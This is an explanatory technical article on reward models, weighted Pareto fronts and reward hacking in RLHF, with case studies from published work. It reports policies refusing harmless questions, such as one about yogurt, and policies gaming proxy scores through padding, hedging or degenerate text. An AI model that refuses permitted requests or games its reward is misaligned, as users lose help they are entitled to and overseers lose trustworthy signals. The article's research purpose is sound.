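# What outputs at the ends of a Pareto front reveal about flawed reward models

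## Reward models, weights and the ends of a Pareto front

A reward model is a neural network that takes a response and returns a score meant to measure some quality, such as the helpfulness or harmlessness of a chatbot's answer or the beauty of a generated picture. Developers use the score to train a second model, called the policy. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is the whole response to a prompt.

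A single score seldom covers every quality developers want, so they often train one reward model per quality and add up the scores with weights. Shifting weight from one reward to another changes how the trained policy behaves, and the best compromises form a Pareto front. At the ends of the front, where almost all the weight is on one reward, policies can refuse harmless questions, surround short answers with caveats, or produce damaged images. One explanation is that the reward was already flawed and the heavy weighting exposed the flaw. There are other explanations, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how reward models produce scores and how training uses them.

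### From pairs of answers to a score

Most reward models for text come from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the practical reason: people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links such choices to hidden scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

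P(y_A beats y_B) = σ(r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the comparisons they have collected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_win) − r(x, y_lose)).

The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

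The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so a safety score of 0.8 is meaningless without the other answers' scores.

The comparisons also don't show why an answer won. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, presumably because it was right, but it was also longer and more hedged. If correct answers in the data often come with caveats, a reward model can fit the data well by rewarding caveats.

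### Training against the score

With the reward model in place, developers adjust the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reward training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the coefficient β as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference. When β is small, the reward has more influence on the result. The penalty exists because reward models are unreliable. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's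 weaknesses instead of improving.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard approach to training on several rewards, which replaces the single score with a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, whose weights add up to one. Each weight vector defines a separate training problem and produces a separate policy, so a fine-grained sweep takes a lot of compute. The weights multiply raw scores, so when two rewards each have a weight of one half, the one with more widely spread scores has more influence on the policy.

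### The front, and which parts of it a weighted sum reaches

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions for reinforcement learning with several rewards. An endpoint is a policy trained with all or nearly all of the weight on one reward.

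Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average score on one reward on the horizontal axis and its average score on the other on the vertical axis. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum moves the line outwards until it touches the last attainable point, so it never selects a policy where the front curves inwards. In an invented example, a system must always give the same one of three answers, with scores (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. But if the weights sum to 1, the middle answer always has a weighted sum of 0.4 and the better of the outer two has at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the middle answer.

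Randomising removes the dent, because a policy that gives each outer answer half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). Qiu and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, the attainable score vectors form a convex shape and weighted sums reach the whole front, whereas for deterministic policies they can miss parts of it. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that weighted sums also reach the whole front with a KL penalty, provided the penalty counts as part of each objective. Language models do randomise, but their parameters restrict which distributions they can represent, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights therefore miss good trade-offs in practice. If so, the missed trade-offs are in the middle of the front, since putting all the weight on one reward always selects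 for the highest attainable score on it. If several policies tie for that score, though, the one selected may do needlessly badly on the other rewards.

### What the optimum looks like

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and most of what one needs to know about endpoints follows from it. Fix a prompt x and write R(y) for the weighted sum Σ w_i r_i(x, y). The task is to choose probabilities π(y|x), adding up to one, that maximise

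Σ_y π(y|x) · R(y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y|x) and set the result to zero:

R(y) − β · (log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives (R(y) + λ − β)/β. Only R(y) in that expression depends on the response, so exponentiating turns everything else into a constant, and

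π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(x, y)/β).

*EXACT* (2026) sets out these steps for a single reward and adds that the solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave whenever β is positive. Zhou and colleagues state the relation for weighted sums. The operation, usually called exponential tilting, multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common training algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this solution. The formula therefore describes the target of training, which a particular run may not reach.

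If reward 1 overvalues a feature by e, responses with that feature receive an undeserved multiplier of exp(w₁e/β). The multiplier is exp(e/β) at the endpoint, where w₁ = 1, and the square root of that at half weight. If the second reward penalizes the feature, its term can cancel what remains, so the flaw no longer appears in the policy's outputs even though reward 1 still overvalues the feature by e.

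### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A user asks a harmless question, and the policy can refuse, answer directly or give a padded answer with the same content at three times the length. The reference policy gives these responses with probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. The safety reward scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and the helpfulness reward scores them 0, 0.7 and 0.9. Both rewards are flawed. The safety reward scores the refusal highest although the question is harmless, and the helpfulness reward scores the padded answer highest although the padding adds no content.

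| Policy | Refusal | Direct | Padded | Mean safety score | Mean helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.0% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| All weight on safety, β = 0.05 | 77.8% | 21.4% | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 safety, 0.2 helpfulness, β = 0.05 | 8.2% | 82.0% | 9.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Equal weights, β = 0.05 | under 0.1% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All weight on helpfulness, β = 0.05 | under 0.1% | 6.4% | 93.6% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
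| All weight on safety, β = 0.2 | 13.5% | 74.5% | 12.0% | 0.81 | 0.63 |

At the safety endpoint, the refusal scores 0.2 points higher than the direct answer. Since 0.2/0.05 = 4, training multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering directly by e⁴, or about 55. A modest error in the score therefore raises those odds from their reference value of 1:15 to roughly 3.6:1, making a rare behaviour the usual one.

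With equal weights, refusals almost disappear. The safety reward still favours refusing by a factor of e², or about 7, but the helpfulness reward disfavours it by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. A developer who looked only at this policy would find nothing wrong with the safety reward. Padding, however, rises from 20% to 42%, because the safety reward penalises it only weakly. How well the middle of a front hides a flaw therefore depends on how strongly the other reward penalises the resulting behaviour. At a safety weight of 0.8, the two flawed rewards together produce a policy that answers directly more often than the reference policy does.

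The table also shows that behavior can change abruptly near an endpoint, with refusals rising from 8% to 78% over the last fifth of the weight range. Jiang and colleagues find more generally that equally spaced weights rarely give equally spaced points on the front.

The last row repeats the safety endpoint with β four times as large. The multiplier on refusals falls from 55 to e, about 2.7, and refusals reach only 13.5%, even though the reward has the same flaw. An endpoint may therefore look healthy just because the KL penalty was strong. The reference policy also matters, because tilting can only multiply the probabilities it already assigns. If the reference policy had refused this question once in a million times, the safety endpoint at β = 0.05 would still refuse it less than once in ten thousand times.

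### Reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable score used in place of the quality one wants, and reward hacking means raising the proxy while that quality stays the same or falls. In the example, with full weight on safety, the model raises the mean safety score from 0.79 to 0.95 by refusing to answer a harmless question.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never scores a worse result strictly higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic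 above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A safe proxy is possible here because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can randomise freely, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. By that standard practically every reward model in use is hackable, so the definition does not help anyone decide whether a particular endpoint has gone wrong.

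In the definition of reward hacking proposed by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*, a score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which in language-model training is the reference policy. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like ordinary human drivers, but a policy trained to maximise average speed makes commutes worse than they were before. The correlation requirement excludes scores that never had anything to do with the goal, and using the base policy's reward as the threshold excludes policies that are merely mediocre. One can test an endpoint policy by checking whether it does worse than the reference policy on a gold measure, meaning a more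 trusted judgement of quality that played no part in training.

### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward hacking grows as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the results. They used reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n, which involves no training and simply keeps the response that the proxy scores highest out of n samples.

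In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d).

Here a and b are fitted constants (α and β in the original), and this b is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

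The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at a/b, twice as far out. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. Between the peak and the return to zero, each further step makes the responses worse, though they are still better than the starting policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues would call this hacking only beyond the return to zero, so an endpoint can be well past the peak without meeting their definition.

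Gao and colleagues discuss the fall in the gold score under the heading of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, though less efficiently. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those on which the reward model was trained. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. Degenerate outputs at the ends of the front fit this explanation well.

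Larger proxies and more preference data both gave higher gold scores. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were scarcely better than chance.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

The shape of the curve has held up, including for methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

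The role of preference data is clearer than it was. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. They also prove an upper limit on the gain over the reference policy in a simplified model where gold scores are normally distributed:

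gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, σ is the spread of the gold scores, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is small, the limit on real quality rises with √K, which accounts for the early part of Gao's curve. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no more useful information, and further optimisation can only fit the proxy's errors. The exact form is less certain than the slowness, because a plain logarithm fitted the data for the smallest proxy almost as well. The experiments also tested only best-of-n and direct application of the tilting formula to sampled responses, without training a policy.

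There is little evidence on whether larger policies hack more or less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result rests on only two sizes, and also cites Rafailov and colleagues' finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

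Two findings about the KL penalty are probably compatible, though they seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner along the same curve, without improving the gold score at any given divergence. They warned that the result might depend on their training settings. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and saw the proxy score go down and the win rate against the reference policy go up. But they compared runs after equal amounts of training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal divergence. If the win rate falls as the policy diverges further, stopping sooner would produce what Fu and colleagues saw. In their ordinary PPO run, the win rate fell so far that, after one pass through the data, a judge model preferred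 the trained policy's answers to the reference policy's in fewer than 1% of cases on a standard benchmark.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing one training run with another. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45. These early figures are rough, since they come from only 84 questions. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

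## What published fronts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour show at their ends

Many papers on fronts for language models use the same inexpensive set-up. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. They picked the more helpful reply in one part of the dataset and the more harmful reply in the other, where the reply they didn't pick is treated as the winner. Three small public models score the answers. Because these papers share prompts and scorers, it is easier here than elsewhere to investigate whether an odd answer comes from the reward or the training method.

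### What the three scorers learned

Ray2333, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, built the harmlessness scorer, *gpt2-large-harmless-reward_model*, by training the old language model GPT-2-large on the harmlessness comparisons alone. It agrees with the annotators on 73.7% of test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Ray2333's helpfulness scorer, *gpt2-large-helpful-reward_model*, was trained on the helpfulness comparisons and agrees on 72.6%. Each scorer therefore prefers the reply that annotators rejected in more than a quarter of cases. Some of those cases will be close calls on which people disagree too, but others may follow a pattern that a policy can exploit. A harmlessness scorer could learn to reward declining to answer, and a helpfulness scorer could learn to reward detail, lists or a friendly tone.

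Unlike the other two scorers, the humour scorer, Hugging Face's *humor-no-humor*, is a small classifier that separates jokes from other text. It has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.95 on its test data, but its page doesn't describe that data. Telling jokes from other text is also a different task from judging whether a reply to a question is funny. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used all three scorers in *Which Preferences to Train On?* and observed that the humour scorer favours brief, casual replies over long explanatory ones. In their prompts, they explain each objective to the policy, and their explanation of humour starts with "keep it brief and casual", which describes what the scorer rewards.

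### One model for eleven weight vectors

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single Llama 2-7B model to cover the whole front, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.2. They put the reward weights before each prompt and used eleven weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, so the model saw both endpoints during training. Answers in the evaluation stop at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which limits how much padding the helpfulness scorer could encourage.

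Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), does something at the endpoints that ordinary weighted training does not. It first rescales every score with a running mean and standard deviation:

rescaled score = (r − mean)/(2 · standard deviation) + 1.

An average response gets 1, and a response two standard deviations below average gets 0. MOC then penalises the policy if the mean squared error between its average rescaled scores and the weights exceeds 0.1. At weights (1, 0), the target for the second reward is 0. Training for an ordinary endpoint ignores the second reward, but this penalty pushes it down until it is more than one standard deviation below average. The penalty also works against raising the first reward far above its average. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the algorithm recomputes the penalty's coefficient at every step.

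The rescaling makes one standard deviation worth half a point, which lets us judge how strong the KL penalty is. At an endpoint, ignoring the extra penalty, the tilting formula multiplies the odds of a response over one that scores a standard deviation lower by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, which is enough to make some uncommon behaviours common.

### Reading the answers

He and colleagues print answers to two prompts, each at three weightings. The first prompt asks how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on humour, the model recommends "a really big hat" to scare the crocodile away. This passable joke but useless advice gives little reason to suspect the humour scorer, since it is roughly what one should expect when helpfulness has no weight and the penalty pushes it down.

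With all the weight on helpfulness, the model's advice is to approach slowly, distract the crocodile with food or scare it away with a pole. This sounds practical and could get someone killed, though harmlessness was not one of the two rewards in this run. The worst text is in the middle of the front, at equal weights, where the advice is to use enchantments and leather armour, as if the crocodile were in a video game, and the answer ends with the non-word "skintemps". He and colleagues describe such balanced answers as light-hearted "without sacrificing utility".

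In the second prompt, the user asks which superpower the model would not want, and the rewards are now harmlessness and helpfulness. At the helpfulness endpoint, the model lists some common superpowers, wishes the user a fun day and says goodbye without answering the question. The model at the harmlessness endpoint is more helpful because it does answer, saying in one short sentence that it would not want the power to run fast.

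The list with the goodbye is the best candidate for a reward flaw among these answers, because it is unhelpful even though helpfulness had all the weight. Perhaps the helpfulness scorer rewards lists and pleasantries. But He and colleagues don't print the scores, so the answer could equally have scored badly and remained because training didn't produce a better one. They also chose the prompts themselves, show one answer per weighting and ran no human evaluation, which they concede would have been stronger evidence. Six answers are enough to suggest what might be wrong with a scorer, but too few to show how often it happens.

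### The same rewards with another method

He and colleagues also compare MOC with *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Yang, Pan and colleagues put reward scores into the prompt and fine-tune the model on responses that have those scores, then steer it by asking for the scores they want. They report needing only about 10% of the GPU hours of a reinforcement-learning baseline. The comparison between MOC and Rewards-in-Context covers five questions, four of them at weights outside the eleven vectors that both methods share.

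| Harmlessness / helpfulness weight | Question | MOC | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 / 0.09 | Who is the Green Arrow? | Oliver Queen | Oliver Queen, but the user should check |
| 0.84 / 0.16 | Do caffeine and sugar make a cold worse? | Sugar does; unsure about caffeine | Both do, with a reason for each |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | How bright does the light have to be? | Bright enough for "brain stimulation" | Bright enough to see clearly |
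| 0.43 / 0.57 | Is a midwife a good idea for a natural birth? | Yes, if trained, licensed and insured | An option, but consult a doctor first |
| 0.03 / 0.97 | Which fruits are good for someone with low potassium? | Bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes | Many fruits are healthy; consult a doctor |

With 97% of the weight on helpfulness, the last answer from Rewards-in-Context sends the user to a doctor, while MOC, with the same scorers, weights and base model, lists fruits. A bad helpfulness reward alone cannot explain this difference, because both methods share it. The hedging does not follow the weights either. Rewards-in-Context hedges when helpfulness has a weight of 0.09, 0.57 or 0.97, but at 0.16 it gives a fuller answer than MOC.

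A defect like this may come from the method. Rewards-in-Context learns by imitation. It generates new responses and keeps those that score well, but unlike PPO, it doesn't optimise the policy directly against the rewards. If few training responses combine a very high helpfulness score with a low harmlessness score, the model has little to imitate near that end of the front. The defect could also be due to chance, since the table shows only one answer per question. Running the helpfulness scorer on both fruit answers would help identify the cause. If the list scores higher, Rewards-in-Context failed to follow a reasonable reward. If the advice to see a doctor scores higher, the scorer is at fault, and MOC's answer doesn't reveal this.

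He and colleagues judge MOC's fruit answer better because it provides the list the user asked for. The list isn't very good, though. Bananas and oranges are rich in potassium, but apples, grapes and most berries are fairly low in it, so the model mostly named common fruits. He and colleagues also knew which answer their own method had produced, and a blind rater with some knowledge of nutrition might have been less generous.

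### Why the metrics can improve while the text gets worse

Papers on these fronts rarely use examples as their main evidence. They report hypervolume, and He and colleagues also report Kendall's tau. Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point, so with two rewards it is an area. Suppose two policies score (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each dominates a rectangle of area 3, the rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, and the hypervolume is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. A third policy that scores (4, 0.5) adds a strip of area 0.5, for a total of 5.5.

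Adding a policy can never reduce the hypervolume. If the harmlessness scorer gives its highest scores to refusals, a policy that refuses everything will extend the front and increase the hypervolume. Any other way of raising a proxy score will have the same effect. Because the scorers used to train the policy also produce the coordinates, Gao and colleagues' curves, on which the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, would appear here as steady progress.

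Kendall's tau measures whether the results come in the order that the weights call for:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order)/(all pairs).

Eleven weight vectors make 55 pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order gives a tau of 0.96. He and colleagues rank the policies by the angle of each point from a reference point at (−2, −2), not by either score alone. A policy can therefore move towards the humour end of the ranking by becoming funnier, or by keeping the same humour score and becoming less helpful. MOC's penalty encourages both. When He and colleagues removed the penalty in a version based on the model Qwen2.5-7B, tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56, which means 12 pairs in the wrong order instead of one, and hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3.

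For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, against 6.1 to 6.8 for the three baselines, and its tau was a perfect 1.00. MOC also produced the response recommending enchantments against a crocodile. The metrics show that the policy responds to its weights and that its outputs score highly, but neither can distinguish a good joke from a string of words that the classifier mislabels as one.

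### How other papers report their endpoints

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one model per reward and average the models' parameters to get the policies in between. The endpoints are therefore ordinary single-reward policies, and a sweep takes little compute. The main results for text are plots with one reward score on each axis. The averaged models do better than a straight line between the two endpoints, but the plots don't show whether the text at the endpoints is good or degenerate. The paper measures hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, and its figures can't be compared with MOC's.

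Rame and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can be wrong, and they prove a result that partly addresses the problem. If the averaged models cover the Pareto front, then for any user whose true preferences are a weighted sum of the proxies, one of those models is optimal. This helps users who want a different balance, but it doesn't correct errors that the proxies share. If two proxies both overrate friendly goodbyes, no weighting of them will suit a user who dislikes friendly goodbyes.

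Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, used newer base models and larger scorers, and they print scores beside their sample answers. Their example prompt asks about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declines and offers ethical strategies instead, scoring 4.7 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explains how an inflated "original" price makes a discount look better, and it still includes an ethical caveat. That answer scores 8.0 and 7.8. Both are fluent and neither is obviously degenerate. (The equal-weight answer scores 5.7 and 5.8, worse than the helpfulness endpoint on both counts, so scores for single answers are a rough guide to the front.)

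The healthier endpoints may be due to better scorers, a stronger base model or weak steering. Karouzos and Aletras used the same scorers to run four rival methods that take the weights as an input, including their own version of MOC. On the Qwen3.5-9B model, changing the weights moved the average harmlessness score by 1.98 points with their method and by only 0.38 with the most responsive rival. A policy that barely reacts to its weights will write normal text at both ends of the front, even if the reward has serious flaws.

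Lee and colleagues tested their endpoints more directly by rescoring each method's existing answers with reward models not used in training. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the half of the front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both axes for every method. Policies in that half refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer rewarded these refusals, but the new scorer penalised them. Lee and colleagues point out that the same response can change sign between the two. The sign means little, because the zero point of a preference-trained score is arbitrary, but if a wrong refusal raises the training score, the reward is flawed. The methods' agreement alone would not have shown this, because they all shared a base model.

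After rescoring, the front from Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the reinforcement-learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method had fitted the particular scorers more than the qualities those scorers were meant to measure.

They also found that the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers put only 26% of pairs of answers from the model before reward training in the same order, about half of what chance would give. Some conflict is legitimate, since HH-RLHF includes dangerous requests. But a good answer about yogurt is both helpful and harmless, and this much disagreement suggests that the harmlessness scorer tends to mark answers down for engaging with the question at all, which may help explain the refusals.

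Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails, a second set of prompts, as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. Yet the example they print from it is a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, the policy outputs a refusal. At equal weights, it lists deer, turkey and other game, with advice to check local laws and get a licence. The second answer is better because hunting for fun is legal in many places.

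## Refusals and evasive answers from harmlessness rewards

When harmlessness had most of the weight, policies trained on the HH-RLHF prompts refused innocent questions, including the one about yogurt. Anthropic, which created the dataset, had encountered the same problem years earlier and traced it to how it had collected its comparisons.

### Anthropic's first harmless policies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early policies that gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

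Their evidence comes from a single 52-billion-parameter preference model (their term for a reward model), which scored replies to both helpfulness and red-teaming prompts. They trained a policy of the same size against it and tracked the policy's average scores on held-out prompts. On red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful replies, the average reached the upper tail of the scores for replies in the comparison data. On helpfulness prompts, it stayed within the ordinary range. The policy had therefore reached a range of harmlessness scores where the preference model had little training data, while it still had room to become more helpful.

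A policy trained on a mixed reward can end up behaving as if it had been trained on harmlessness alone, because refusing is the easier way to raise the score. Bai and colleagues explain that the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful reply takes much more skill. The KL penalty did little to prevent this in their training. Its coefficient was usually 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, a difference that corresponds to winning only 52% of comparisons.

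The comparisons came from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and, in the red-teaming task, picked the more harmful of two replies to continue the conversation. For a single pair, it makes no difference whether the annotator marks the better reply or the worse one. But after the first turn, each new pair followed a reply chosen for being harmful, so the data showed the preference model what to avoid and gave it almost no examples of handling a harmful request skilfully. Bai and colleagues wanted a policy that acts like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

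Two details of the dataset probably made the gap wider. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference. Someone who has to pick the more harmful of two harmless replies has little reason for a strong preference, so this filter likely removed pairs containing a curt refusal and a thoughtful one. Also, 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons used replies from the project's first model, while 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons used better replies, from best-of-n sampling or later policies.

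The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Like changing the weights, this makes refusals rarer but doesn't correct the scores the reward model gives them. For future datasets, they recommended asking people to choose the best reply.

### What Constitutional AI changed

Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explained more bluntly in *Constitutional AI* that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

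This explanation differs slightly from the first. The preference model would have scored curt and thoughtful refusals about the same if the data merely lacked good replies, but it would have scored curt refusals higher if crowdworkers actively preferred evasion. *Constitutional AI* mentions both causes without separating them.

The new method replaced people's harmlessness labels with a language model's. A model trained only for helpfulness answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers using written principles, and revised those answers. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the revisions and had it produce pairs of replies. Another model then chose the less harmful reply in each pair, following one of 16 principles drawn at random. The researchers trained a new preference model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement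 learning as before.

The final policy was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers rated it more harmless than a policy trained on human labels for both qualities. Differences other than the new reward also contributed to this lead. The final policy started from a model already fine-tuned on non-evasive rewrites, while the other started from a plain pretrained model. The raters also had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so part of the lead came from the change in rating criteria.

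The new reward was also flawed. Policies trained on it for too long became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. In one example, the policy rejects the idea that white people are superior, then calls the user worthy "exactly as you are". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and made the labels less extreme. This seemed to help, but they judged it by reading samples.

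### An imbalance in one per cent of the data

*Constitutional AI* changed too many things at once to show that the comparisons alone were the cause. A mishap at OpenAI comes closer to showing this. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's first policy trained with human safety data got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set.

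Annotators had collected and rated four replies to each prompt. Their instructions required variety but didn't specify how often the replies to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-rated replies, and across the safety data refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The resulting reward model gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same average score as helpful answers. The safety comparisons that led to this made up just 1% of the reward model's data, and the other 99% concerned helpfulness.

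To correct the imbalance, the researchers replaced one mediocre reply to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A policy trained with the corrected data no longer refused everything, but in a blind human evaluation it still refused 15% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for a policy trained without safety data. It refused, for example, a question about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

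### Training on a safety classifier alone

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, tested what happens when the reward contains no helpfulness term at all. They study chatbots whose answers pass through a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, which outputs a probability t that an answer is unsafe. If t is 0.5 or more, a filter replaces the answer with a refusal. In their "guard-only" experiment, the reward is

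|t − 0.5|.

An answer earns the highest reward when the classifier is certain that it is safe or certain that it is dangerous. Plainly dangerous answers score this well because the filter is expected to catch them. The reward is therefore an unusual proxy for harmlessness, but a policy can still earn close to the maximum by always refusing.

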